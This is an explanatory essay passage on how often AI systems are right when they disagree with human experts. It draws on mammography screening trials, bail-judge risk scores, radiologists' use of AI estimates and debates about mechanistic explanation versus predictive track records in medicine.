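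In every row, the side that saw no cancer was usually right. Screening finds cancer in only about one woman in 200, so most alarms are false, whether they come from an AI or a radiologist. An AI that called every mammogram normal would be right in nearly all its disagreements with radiologists, but it would be useless because it would never detect cancer.

A fairer test compares the cases that only one side flagged. In Germany, 9% of the AI's alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.25% of the radiologists' suspicions about mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. This comparison still favors the AI slightly, because the alert appeared after one radiologist's reading, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers anyway. On the other hand, radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet know how many of those women had cancer.

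The German AI's alerts also had a much higher yield than the 1.0% in Stockholm, partly because it raised fewer of them. Its makers had set it so that only the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms could trigger an alert, whereas the Stockholm AI flagged about 5%. How often an AI is right when it contradicts radiologists therefore depends partly on the threshold chosen for it. A higher threshold makes its alerts right more often but also makes it flag fewer cancers.

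### Cancers that appear years later

Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk with Initial Concordance*, reports that researchers at a hospital in Seoul ran an AI on the mammograms of 82,899 women, compared its findings with the radiologists', and tracked who developed breast cancer over the next five years. Cancer developed in 0.59% of the women whom neither had flagged as suspicious. It developed in 3.74% of those whom both had flagged, even though initial tests had found no cancer. Women whom only the AI had flagged had 2.3 times the risk of women whom neither had flagged. The risk was just 15% higher for women whom only the radiologist had flagged.

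The AI's apparent clear win may be misleading, because the two groups probably had different chances of an early diagnosis. If a radiologist suspects cancer, the woman has further tests, and a cancer found in those tests would not count as a future cancer. A cancer that only the AI had noticed would go undiagnosed until later, and would then count in the AI's favour. So the comparison may leave out many of the radiologists' successes but include the AI's.

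The result also shows that a warning can be informative even if it is usually false. Among women with dense breasts, which make tumours harder to see on a mammogram, about 1.9% of those flagged only by the AI developed cancer within five years. The radiologist's "normal" was therefore right for about 98% of them, but they were still at higher risk than women whom neither had flagged. The AI may have detected early changes in the tissue instead of cancers. The women in the study were unusually young for breast screening, with an average age of 43, and 87% had dense breasts, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

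Another Korean study handled the missing outcomes better. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 454 women who had survived cancer in one breast and then developed it in the other. Their hospital often used ultrasound as well as mammograms, so doctors also found 145 cancers that both the radiologists and the AI had missed on the mammogram. Both had detected 205 cancers, the AI alone 66 and the radiologists alone 38. So when they disagreed about a woman who had cancer, the AI was right 63% of the time.

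Jung and colleagues also ran the AI on the mammograms of 454 similar survivors who had no new cancer. It flagged 28 of them, and radiologists had read 25 of those as normal. Across both groups, the AI was right about 66 of the 91 women whom only it had flagged, or 73%. But half of the women in this sample had a new cancer, compared with 454 of the 15,859 survivors from whom the researchers chose them. If the AI alone flagged the same share of all 15,405 survivors without a new cancer, it would raise about 850 false alarms, and only about 7% of the women whom it alone flagged would have cancer. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers had matched the women without a new cancer to the others by age and breast density.

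*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers, confirmed by tissue samples or later diagnosis. Because it included only cancers, it can't measure false alarms. The AI had missed 15 of them and human readers 11. These counts don't show that the radiologists were better, because several people had read each mammogram, and a cancer could count as missed by the AI if just one of them had spotted it. The study is more useful for comparing the cancers each side missed. Those missed by the AI had a median size of 9 mm, and those missed by people 21 mm. Fourteen radiologists who examined the images later also tended to rate the human-missed cancers as more suspicious, although this difference could be due to chance. People had apparently overlooked some fairly large tumours that radiologists could recognise on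 a second look.

### Disputes that radiologists settled themselves

Outside breast screening, the outcomes are often less informative. In the blood-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, nobody independently decided whether the radiologist or the AI had been right. The best available evidence is a second scan within 30 days, which only 1,375 of 35,896 patients had. When a radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. These percentages suggest that this group had only about 26 patients.

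Even for those 26, the second scan doesn't establish who was right about the first, because a clot on it could be either new or one that the radiologist had missed. Patients who return within a month are also more likely to still have symptoms, so the AI may have been right more often about them than about patients who didn't return. And the same AI and radiologists who could see its output judged the second scans, so those judgments were not independent.

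Radiologists also disagreed with the AI less over time, rejecting 30% of its flags in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have started to defer to it too readily. It is unclear which explanation is right, because the study has no separate record of which flags were correct.

In many other studies, more senior radiologists judge the disagreements. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found at least one difference in 546. A chest radiologist reviewed the differences and sided with the report in all but two. The software may have been poor at this task, or the radiologist may have repeated colleagues' mistakes. Only later scans or biopsies could show whether a nodule that all the radiologists ignored was dangerous.

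In *External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, three senior radiologists settled the disputes by discussion and left out scans on which they couldn't reach a confident verdict. This makes the remaining answers more reliable, but we learn least from the study about the disputes that are hardest to resolve.

### Better together, but who was right?

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided many of these problems by assigning women at random. HealthDay (2026) reports that 105,934 women had either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. In the AI group, Lund University explains, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

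Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, according to ecancer. False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without. Lund University reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Over the next two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings. The trial was designed to show that AI support didn't lead to more interval cancers, and it showed this. The difference between 93 and 82 is small enough to be due to chance.

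Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could show how many were worth finding.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence that radiologists can do better with AI than without it, but it doesn't show who was right when the AI and radiologists disagreed. Nobody recorded separate verdicts from the AI and from two unaided radiologists on the same mammogram. Radiologists in the AI group saw its marks before they decided, and the AI also influenced how many of them read each mammogram.

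A team can improve even when the AI is wrong in most disputes. Suppose an AI raises 1,000 alarms that radiologists would not have raised, and 900 of them are false. If the radiologists accept 80 of the 100 correct alarms and 50 of the false ones, they find 80 more cancers and recall 50 women unnecessarily. The women screened are better off because the radiologists could tell which alarms to take seriously.

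### Beyond breast screening

The percentages in these studies would not apply to other fields, or even other diseases, because base rates differ. Cancer is much rarer among screened women than clots were among the patients in the blood-clot study.

Verification bias also affects other fields where a decision determines whether anyone learns the truth. A bank finds out whether borrowers repay only if it lends them money. It will eventually learn who was right if an AI would have refused a loan that the bank granted, but not if the AI would have granted a loan that the bank refused. Weather forecasts don't have this problem, because everyone can see whether it rained, whatever the forecaster said.

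The Stockholm figures also suggest that an AI can add information that a second expert doesn't. When one radiologist and the AI flagged a mammogram, the cancer yield was 9.7%, compared with 1.4% when both radiologists flagged it and the AI did not. This may depend on the AI's training. The German software learned partly from biopsy results and later screenings, so it could pick up signs of cancer that radiologists don't look for.

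None of these studies shows how often an AI is right when it contradicts an expert consensus, because the AI disagreed with only one radiologist or a few. Van Winkel and colleagues showed their 26 disputed cancers to 14 radiologists, who agreed poorly with one another about what they saw, so there may be no consensus on mammograms like these.

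## Do experts know when to overrule an AI?

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a prisoner on parole would reoffend. In all but one, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians. But Meehl also described a case in which a clinician should overrule the rule. In his example, a rule predicts, on good evidence, that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The rule does not account for broken legs, so the clinician should predict that he will stay at home.

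Later evidence mostly favoured the rules. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. They did relatively worse when they had interviews, even though you would expect an interview to help them discover a broken leg.

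An override is a human's decision to act against an AI's recommendation. Hardly anyone disputes that experts should override in a broken-leg case, where they know a decisive fact that the AI lacks, but it is unclear how many real overrides are of this kind. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges and risk scores. It distinguishes relevant facts that are missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, from noise, such as the judge's tiredness. Both can influence a judge but not an algorithm. The review finds that judges often override the scores, but that there is little evidence on when this helps.

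Bad overrides can easily outweigh good ones. Suppose a rule is right in 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and 20 of its 100 errors are broken-leg cases that an expert recognises. If she overrules it only in those 20, she is right in 920 cases. If she also overrules it in 180 others, because of impressions unrelated to the outcome, she corrects about 15 more errors but introduces about 165 new ones, so she is right in only about 770.

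### Judges and a risk score

Bail judges decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 of these judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm added up points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

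A judge may override the algorithm just because she is more lenient, without disagreeing about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how many of those 80 missed court or were arrested again, and how many would have if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

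Some of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would be people she had detained, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases almost at random to the judges on duty, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results indicate what happens when such people go free. The researchers fitted a line through all the judges' results and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone below that score.

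The defendants whom judges released got into trouble 2.4 percentage points more often than those whom the algorithm would have released. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The second figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. But 15.9% of the defendants whom judges released got into trouble, and an estimated 14.7% would have if judges had released everyone. If that estimate is right, the defendants whom judges jailed were, on average, less likely to get into trouble than those they released.

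These results depend on the extended line, but other ways of estimating the missing outcomes gave similar answers. The judges also don't seem to have been pursuing some other goal. The law told them to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, and about 90% still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers gave more weight to serious crimes. The algorithm wasn't especially sophisticated, and an estimated 95% of judges did worse than a more modern one.

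### What the better judges knew

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This wasn't just luck, since a judge's results in the first half of her cases helped predict her results in the second half. But individual results were noisy, so Angelova and colleagues could only sort the judges roughly into a stronger and a weaker group.

The stronger judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones and overrode the algorithm about as often. Former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges, but sex, race, party and a law degree made no clear difference. Both groups used the information in the risk score in much the same way. Two models, each built to imitate one group's decisions from that information alone, performed almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the original algorithm. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker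 judges did worse than theirs. So the difference between the groups probably came from how the judges used information that the algorithm didn't have.

The weaker judges were more reluctant than the stronger judges to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release defendants whose files listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. They also overreacted when a defendant in an unrelated case was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

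In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger ones said they gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and money. The last three can matter in ways that a points score misses. For example, a defendant who misses court because of an addiction may turn up if the judge orders treatment, and the stronger judges did order treatment more often.

Bail judges have little opportunity to discover important facts that an AI lacks. They generally decide from a written report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. Experts who spend more time with people might discover more of these facts.

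### Advisers who talk to students

Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied such experts at Georgia State University, where software warned advisers about students at risk of failing. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the students in one arm of a randomised trial and recorded actions such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

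Schechtman and colleagues compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If advisers used relevant facts from their conversations to choose whom to help, students who received a particular kind of help should later have differed from those who didn't in their grades or their chances of staying enrolled. The researchers found such differences for five kinds of help. They estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information that an algorithm lacked. The advisers mentioned money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances in their notes.

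But the test can't establish that the advisers chose well. A kind of help that benefited everyone who got it would pass even if advisers had handed it out at random. Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that data of this kind can never settle the question alone. They also had no access to the risk scores the advisers saw, so they couldn't identify when an adviser overruled the software. The study makes it likely that advisers used facts the software didn't have, but it doesn't show how often their overrides were right.

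The programme as a whole raised the six-year graduation rate at Georgia State by seven percentage points. The trial found no significant benefit at any of the other ten institutions, so the result may depend on Georgia State's advisers or on something else about the university.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

An expert who sees an AI's estimate can also move part of the way towards it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists do this by asking 227 of them to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both.

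The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its estimates didn't make them more accurate on average, although they did move towards it. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their errors by about 4%. So the radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's estimates. (The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists, so the study can't show whether the AI was ever right against all five.)

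Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. One was giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a disease at 20%, and the AI then gives an estimate that is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If this is entirely new evidence, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 4 by ten, which gives 10 to 4, or 71%. According to the researchers' model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence only 0.26 of its proper weight and their own 0.88 (as powers of the odds). The typical radiologist would therefore end up at

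0.25^0.88 × 10^0.26 ≈ 0.54,

which is a probability of only 35%.

Their other mistake was treating the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 60% chance of disease, and the AI, which has detected the same shadow, estimates 40%. The AI's estimate is well above the 10% base rate, so if she counts it as separate evidence, she will raise hers to about 69%, even with the low weight she gives the AI. But she has already taken the shadow into account. If the AI has detected nothing else, she has no reason to raise her estimate, and the AI's lower figure might even be a reason to reduce it.

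Underweighting the AI would only have wasted some of its benefit, but the second mistake made some readings worse. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to raise their own, although the best use of the same information would have been to lower it. The AI's estimates improved readings when they strongly indicated that a condition was absent and worsened them when they were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

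Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend dividing up the cases. The AI's estimate would determine whether it decides alone or a radiologist decides without seeing its output, and only a few cases would go to a radiologist who sees it. They add that many more cases should go to radiologists who see the AI's output if training could correct the two mistakes. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), that the AI should decide when it is confident and people should decide when it isn't. Showing people the AI's predictions did no harm in that experiment, but it had almost no benefit.

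The trade magazine Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which an AI's help improved people's results when they were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

### Physicians who followed a wrong label

The experts discussed so far mostly gave an AI too little weight, but Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians gave one too much. They recruited 241 people online who said they were physicians, and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed attention checks. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient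 had recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. The physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100 where the right answer was 50.

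Physicians made the label look more accurate by acting on it. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other. To discover that the label was wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone. Even that comparison was weak evidence, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the rates would differ by at least 14 percentage points about a third of the time by chance. A physician who trusted the AI at the start could reasonably have kept believing in a modest difference in sensitivity.

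The mistakes of the 118 physicians in the second experiment are harder to excuse. This time the drug was useless, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. The first rating is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have ignored how well the untreated patients did. People often make this mistake without any AI, so only the gap between the two ratings can be attributed to the label.

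Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been sensible here. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no reason to think the AI was untested. In ordinary practice, a doctor would often be wrong to abandon a validated system after a few dozen patients.

Other experts are less influenced by AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective university, in which admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models often gave the same applicant different scores, but a more favourable score hardly changed the chance of admission. Admissions has no agreed right answer, so we can't tell whether the officers were using good judgement or just ignoring the scores.

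### Can an expert tell from the inside?

Meehl's clinician has a fact that the rule lacks, but so did the weaker bail judges when they detained people without a telephone number. For an override to be good, the missing fact must also make a large difference to the outcome in the particular case, as a broken leg does. An unrelated defendant's crime makes almost no difference, however vividly the judge remembers it. The fact must also be new to the AI. A radiologist who overrules an AI because of a faint shadow may be reacting to something the AI has already taken into account, but if she does so because she knows the patient had surgery last week, she is using a fact that an AI limited to the image lacks.

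An expert can usually check whether the AI had a certain fact. She will find it much harder to tell how much the fact matters, because she has to rely on the same judgement that is in dispute. The weaker judges presumably found their reasons convincing too. In the fact-checking experiment, people relied on the AI too little, more because they overrated their own judgement than because they distrusted the AI.

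Experience doesn't seem to make experts better at knowing when to overrule an AI. It didn't distinguish the stronger judges from the weaker ones, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu et al. in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from the AI. They also cite a finding by Martin that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. Public pressure may not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges followed recommendations to detain much more often just before an election, with little change in misconduct.

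Some experts seem to sense when an AI is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga et al. in which staff who screened calls about child welfare were less likely to follow the displayed risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

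A record of how past overrides turned out is a better guide than the expert's confidence, but experts seldom get one. A bail judge never learns what the people she detained would have done, and the mammography panels didn't learn at the time which of the women they sent home had cancer. An employer could record each override and the expert's reason for it, then check later which reasons were good. Many real broken-leg cases would be too rare for such a record to cover. In those cases, the expert has to rely on understanding how the unusual fact affects the outcome, as anyone can understand why a broken leg would keep someone from going to the cinema.

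## Does understanding the cause count for more than predicting well?

A cardiologist who disagrees with an opaque AI model can usually explain why she expects something to happen, while the only evidence for the model's prediction is its track record. It is tempting to side with the cardiologist because she can explain her prediction.

In medicine, the explanation is often mechanistic, describing how one part of the body acts on the next to produce an effect. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, quotes an example from the philosopher Jeremy Howick. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. The left ventricle may then contract before it has filled, so the heart pumps too little blood. These early, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that leads to sudden death. It seemed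 to follow that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives, and doctors prescribed them widely.

### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this theory. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients with extra beats after a heart attack first tried the drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as the theory required, in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo in the main trial.

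After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients treated. A simple comparison of death rates had refuted a detailed explanation, but the investigators still didn't know why the drugs had killed people.

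Howick concludes that relying on mechanisms can be fatal when the body's workings are complex and poorly understood. Explanations with many steps are also less likely to be true than they seem. If an explanation has five steps and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Leefmann also presents a different interpretation by Bennett Holman, who argues that cardiologists never agreed on the theory as much as it appeared. Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the idea that extra beats bring on sudden death, wanted to suppress them in only a minority of patients. But the US drug regulator and the drug companies held a conference on what evidence the drugs would need for approval. The conference's leader, who had industry support, prevented critical discussion, and the conference decided that suppressing extra beats was enough for approval.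 An outsider could easily have mistaken this decision for a consensus. Even if Holman is right, it took a count of deaths to expose the mistake.

CAST also shows a limit of prediction. Extra beats were a risk factor for sudden death, so an AI that used them to identify patients in danger could have built up an excellent record. But doctors wrongly assumed that removing the extra beats would remove the danger, and they could not have discovered this mistake from the AI's record.

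### The clinic where more mothers died

Ignaz Semmelweis had the right figures but no explanation that his colleagues accepted. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. About 10% of the mothers in the First Clinic died of puerperal fever, compared with less than 4% in the Second, according to *Explanations and Causal Judgments Are Differentially Sensitive to Covariation and Mechanism Information*. Women rightly begged to go to the Second Clinic, and they didn't need to know why it was safer.

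Semmelweis needed to know the cause because he wanted to make the First Clinic safer, and he couldn't tell from the death rates what to change. He considered several explanations and came to suspect that doctors and students were carrying something from the corpses they dissected to the women they examined. The Second Clinic's midwives did no dissections. In 1847 he had the First Clinic's staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the clinic's death rate fell to about the level of the Second Clinic's.

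Many doctors still rejected Semmelweis's conclusion, partly because it didn't fit their theories of disease. Germ theory, which would have explained it, became generally accepted only decades later. The conflict with existing theory was a reason to examine the figures carefully, but a large fall in deaths after a deliberate change was much stronger evidence than the theories it contradicted. Yet Semmelweis probably wouldn't have thought of the chlorine solution without his own rough idea of the mechanism.

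### Treatments that nobody can explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such examples to defend opaque AI. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, summarise the argument that doctors' recommendations can be as opaque as an AI's output and rest just as much on mere association, so producing good results matters more than explaining them. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London's warning that patients suffer when people value explanations above careful testing. If an opaque model finds 90 of every 100 tumours and one that people can understand finds 80, choosing the second means missing ten more tumours in every 100.

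But the comparison with lithium favours AI too much. Doctors have given lithium to patients and compared the results with what happened without it, so they know that it helps even though they don't know how. A model that has only predicted outcomes accurately hasn't passed that kind of test. London's argument therefore supports trusting a model only on the type of question people have tested it on.

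Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a more general case for the record. On their view, hospital staff can justifiably believe that an AI has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy if the AI is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Staff don't have to follow the calculation. They can judge its reliability from four kinds of evidence:

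- comparisons with known solutions and experimental data
- checks that a result doesn't merely reflect a quirk of the model
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

The last item, expert approval, causes difficulty when an AI contradicts a consensus. If that approval is part of the reason for trusting the AI, the experts' rejection of its conclusion weakens that reason. The other three kinds of evidence then have to be strong enough on their own.

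Durán and Jongsma are not entirely clear whether transparency is necessary. They deny in their abstract that their account requires it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient.

They also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Two doctors may accept the same estimate of a premature baby's risk of infection and still disagree about whether to give antibiotics immediately.

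### What an explanation adds

With a good explanation, you can tell when a pattern will stop holding. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill led the first randomised controlled trial, which tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but according to *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, Hill didn't think they established that the drug was effective, because he knew how bacteria become resistant. Someone who had only the trial's results might have expected the benefit to last, while someone who understood resistance would have expected it to shrink as resistant bacteria survived and multiplied.

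Without an explanation, it is hard to know how widely a result applies. CAST included only people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they applied the trial's result to patients with other heart conditions, such as stable coronary artery disease. Their caution was understandable, because nobody knew why the drugs had killed people, so nobody could say who else was at risk. A hospital faces the same difficulty when it buys an opaque AI whose good record comes from a different group of patients.

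Explanations also make errors easier to find. CAST showed where the theory had failed, because the drugs suppressed the extra beats but this didn't prevent deaths. When an opaque model is wrong, its users may learn only that the answer was wrong. An expert who understands a process can also work out how an unusual fact would affect it, as with the broken leg. But these advantages depend on the explanation being true, and a false explanation can be just as persuasive.

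### Correlation and mechanism

Some philosophers think that causal claims need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that the health sciences use both to establish causes. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) defends a current version of this thesis. If A and B are correlated, A may cause B, B may cause A, something else may cause both, or the correlation may be due to chance. To establish that A causes B, investigators therefore have to show that the correlation is genuine and that some mechanism could account for its size.

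This standard is less demanding than it sounds, because investigators don't have to know how the mechanism works. A good randomised trial rules out many other explanations for a correlation, so it is itself evidence that some mechanism exists. Lithium can meet the standard. The CAST drugs had a plausible mechanism but didn't meet it when doctors began to prescribe them, because nobody had shown that patients who took them were less likely to die.

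Critics reply that evidence of mechanisms is too unreliable to be a requirement. Howick points out that theories about the body led people to recommend bloodletting and putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. More recently, aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, received accelerated approval in the United States largely on mechanistic evidence and later failed. Alex Broadbent calls the discovery of mechanisms a good goal of research but "a lousy method". As *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* observes, these cases count against relying on a mechanism alone. The Russo–Williamson thesis forbids that too. A harder case for the thesis would be a treatment that clearly works in large trials although every proposed mechanism has failed. Its defenders would have to say that the trials had already shown that an unknown mechanism exists, and then the second requirement would add little to the first.

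### Is opacity really the problem?

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding the world with an AI model is not its opacity but what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and after enough moves the board is segregated. The model is completely transparent, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise. Evidence that real people's preferences had an effect like this came many years later.

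A transparent model can thus fail to explain anything real, and Sullivan thinks an opaque one can provide understanding if the link is strong enough. But the link is hard to establish without knowing what the model relies on. Schelling's readers knew they had to investigate people's preferences about their neighbours. If a neural network predicts schizophrenia from hospital records, researchers may not know which of thousands of patterns to investigate. Pesapane and Sardanelli (2025), in *Keeping AI in medicine and radiology within the framework of scientific method*, add that a model may rely on something that is causally relevant but has no equivalent in human concepts, or on something spurious. An expert therefore can't conclude that a pattern is spurious just because they don't recognise it.

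Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medicine tries to find causes, while machine learning finds only correlations. As long as medicine has that aim, they say, AI can't be an authority in it and should remain one of the doctor's tools. They adopt Dylan Popowicz's view that doctors owe their authority to the method of inquiry they have learned, which lets them tell patients what counts as a good reason for believing something. They admit that doctors use treatments they can't explain, but reply to London that medicine tries to close these gaps, for example with randomised trials.

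Trials are an awkward example for Kerasidou and Kerasidou, because a trial can show that a treatment works, or that it kills, without showing why. Their conclusion also doesn't settle whom to believe, since people can trust an instrument's record without regarding the instrument as an authority. They cite Ramón Alvarado's view that accepting something because it works is a pragmatic choice and doesn't give us a reason to think it true. That may be right about a treatment that makes patients feel better. But if a diagnostic system works, its diagnoses are usually correct, which is a reason to think the next one is too.

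### Two questions about a patient

Suppose doctors expect a patient to remain stable and can explain why, while an AI predicts that she will deteriorate but can't explain why. If the AI has been right in 80 of 100 similar disagreements, and nothing sets this patient apart, it is probably right again, because its record measures how well it predicts what happens under the usual care. The doctors' explanation deserves more weight if the care is about to change, since a low predicted risk may depend on the treatment that patients normally receive, as it did for a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk.

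"Will this drug help?" is a different kind of question, because it asks what would happen with the drug and what would happen without it. Suppose that doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, and that the hospital's records don't show how ill each patient was:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Less ill | 8 of 200 (4%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
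| All patients | 248 of 1,000 (25%) | 120 of 1,000 (12%) |

An AI that learned from these records could correctly predict that patients on the drug will die about twice as often as the others, and its forecasts could be perfectly calibrated. But the drug reduces deaths in both groups. If the hospital stopped using it for all 2,000 patients, the AI's 12% forecast for patients not on the drug would imply 240 deaths, but 450 would die.

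Experts who know that doctors reserve the drug for the sickest patients have a good reason to reject the conclusion that it is harmful. But this doesn't show that they are right about its benefits, and neither would a theory of how it works. A randomised trial would show whether they are, because chance would decide who got the drug, so the patients who got it would be about as ill on average as those who didn't.

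An opaque model can also be good at estimating whether a drug will help, if it has the right kind of record. *Response*, a reply to Durán and Jongsma, argues that they confuse unexplained correlations with opacity and overlook established methods for inferring causes. A simple, readable formula may contain only correlations, while a neural network trained on randomised trials may estimate a drug's effects well.

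Suppose such a network predicts that a drug will help 500 of 1,000 patients but not the other 500, and a new trial gives the drug to a random half of each group. In the group expected to benefit, 25 of the 250 patients who get the drug die, compared with 50 of the 250 who don't. In the other group, 40 of 250 die with the drug and 40 of 250 die without it. This would be strong evidence that the network can identify the patients whom the drug helps, even if nobody knew how. Specialists with only a theory about who should benefit would have a weaker case.

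### When an AI proposes a cause

Some AI systems, such as language models, can offer a mechanism as well as a record, and experts can test that mechanism as they would test a colleague's idea. Suppose specialists think a drug is useless for a kidney disease, but an AI concludes that it helps by blocking an enzyme that causes kidney-damaging inflammation. Jones and colleagues recommend working out what features such a mechanism would have and then looking for them. Researchers could measure whether the drug blocks the enzyme in patients and whether inflammation then falls. They would still need a trial to see whether patients' kidneys stay healthier, because the CAST drugs passed the equivalent of the earlier tests but failed in the trial.

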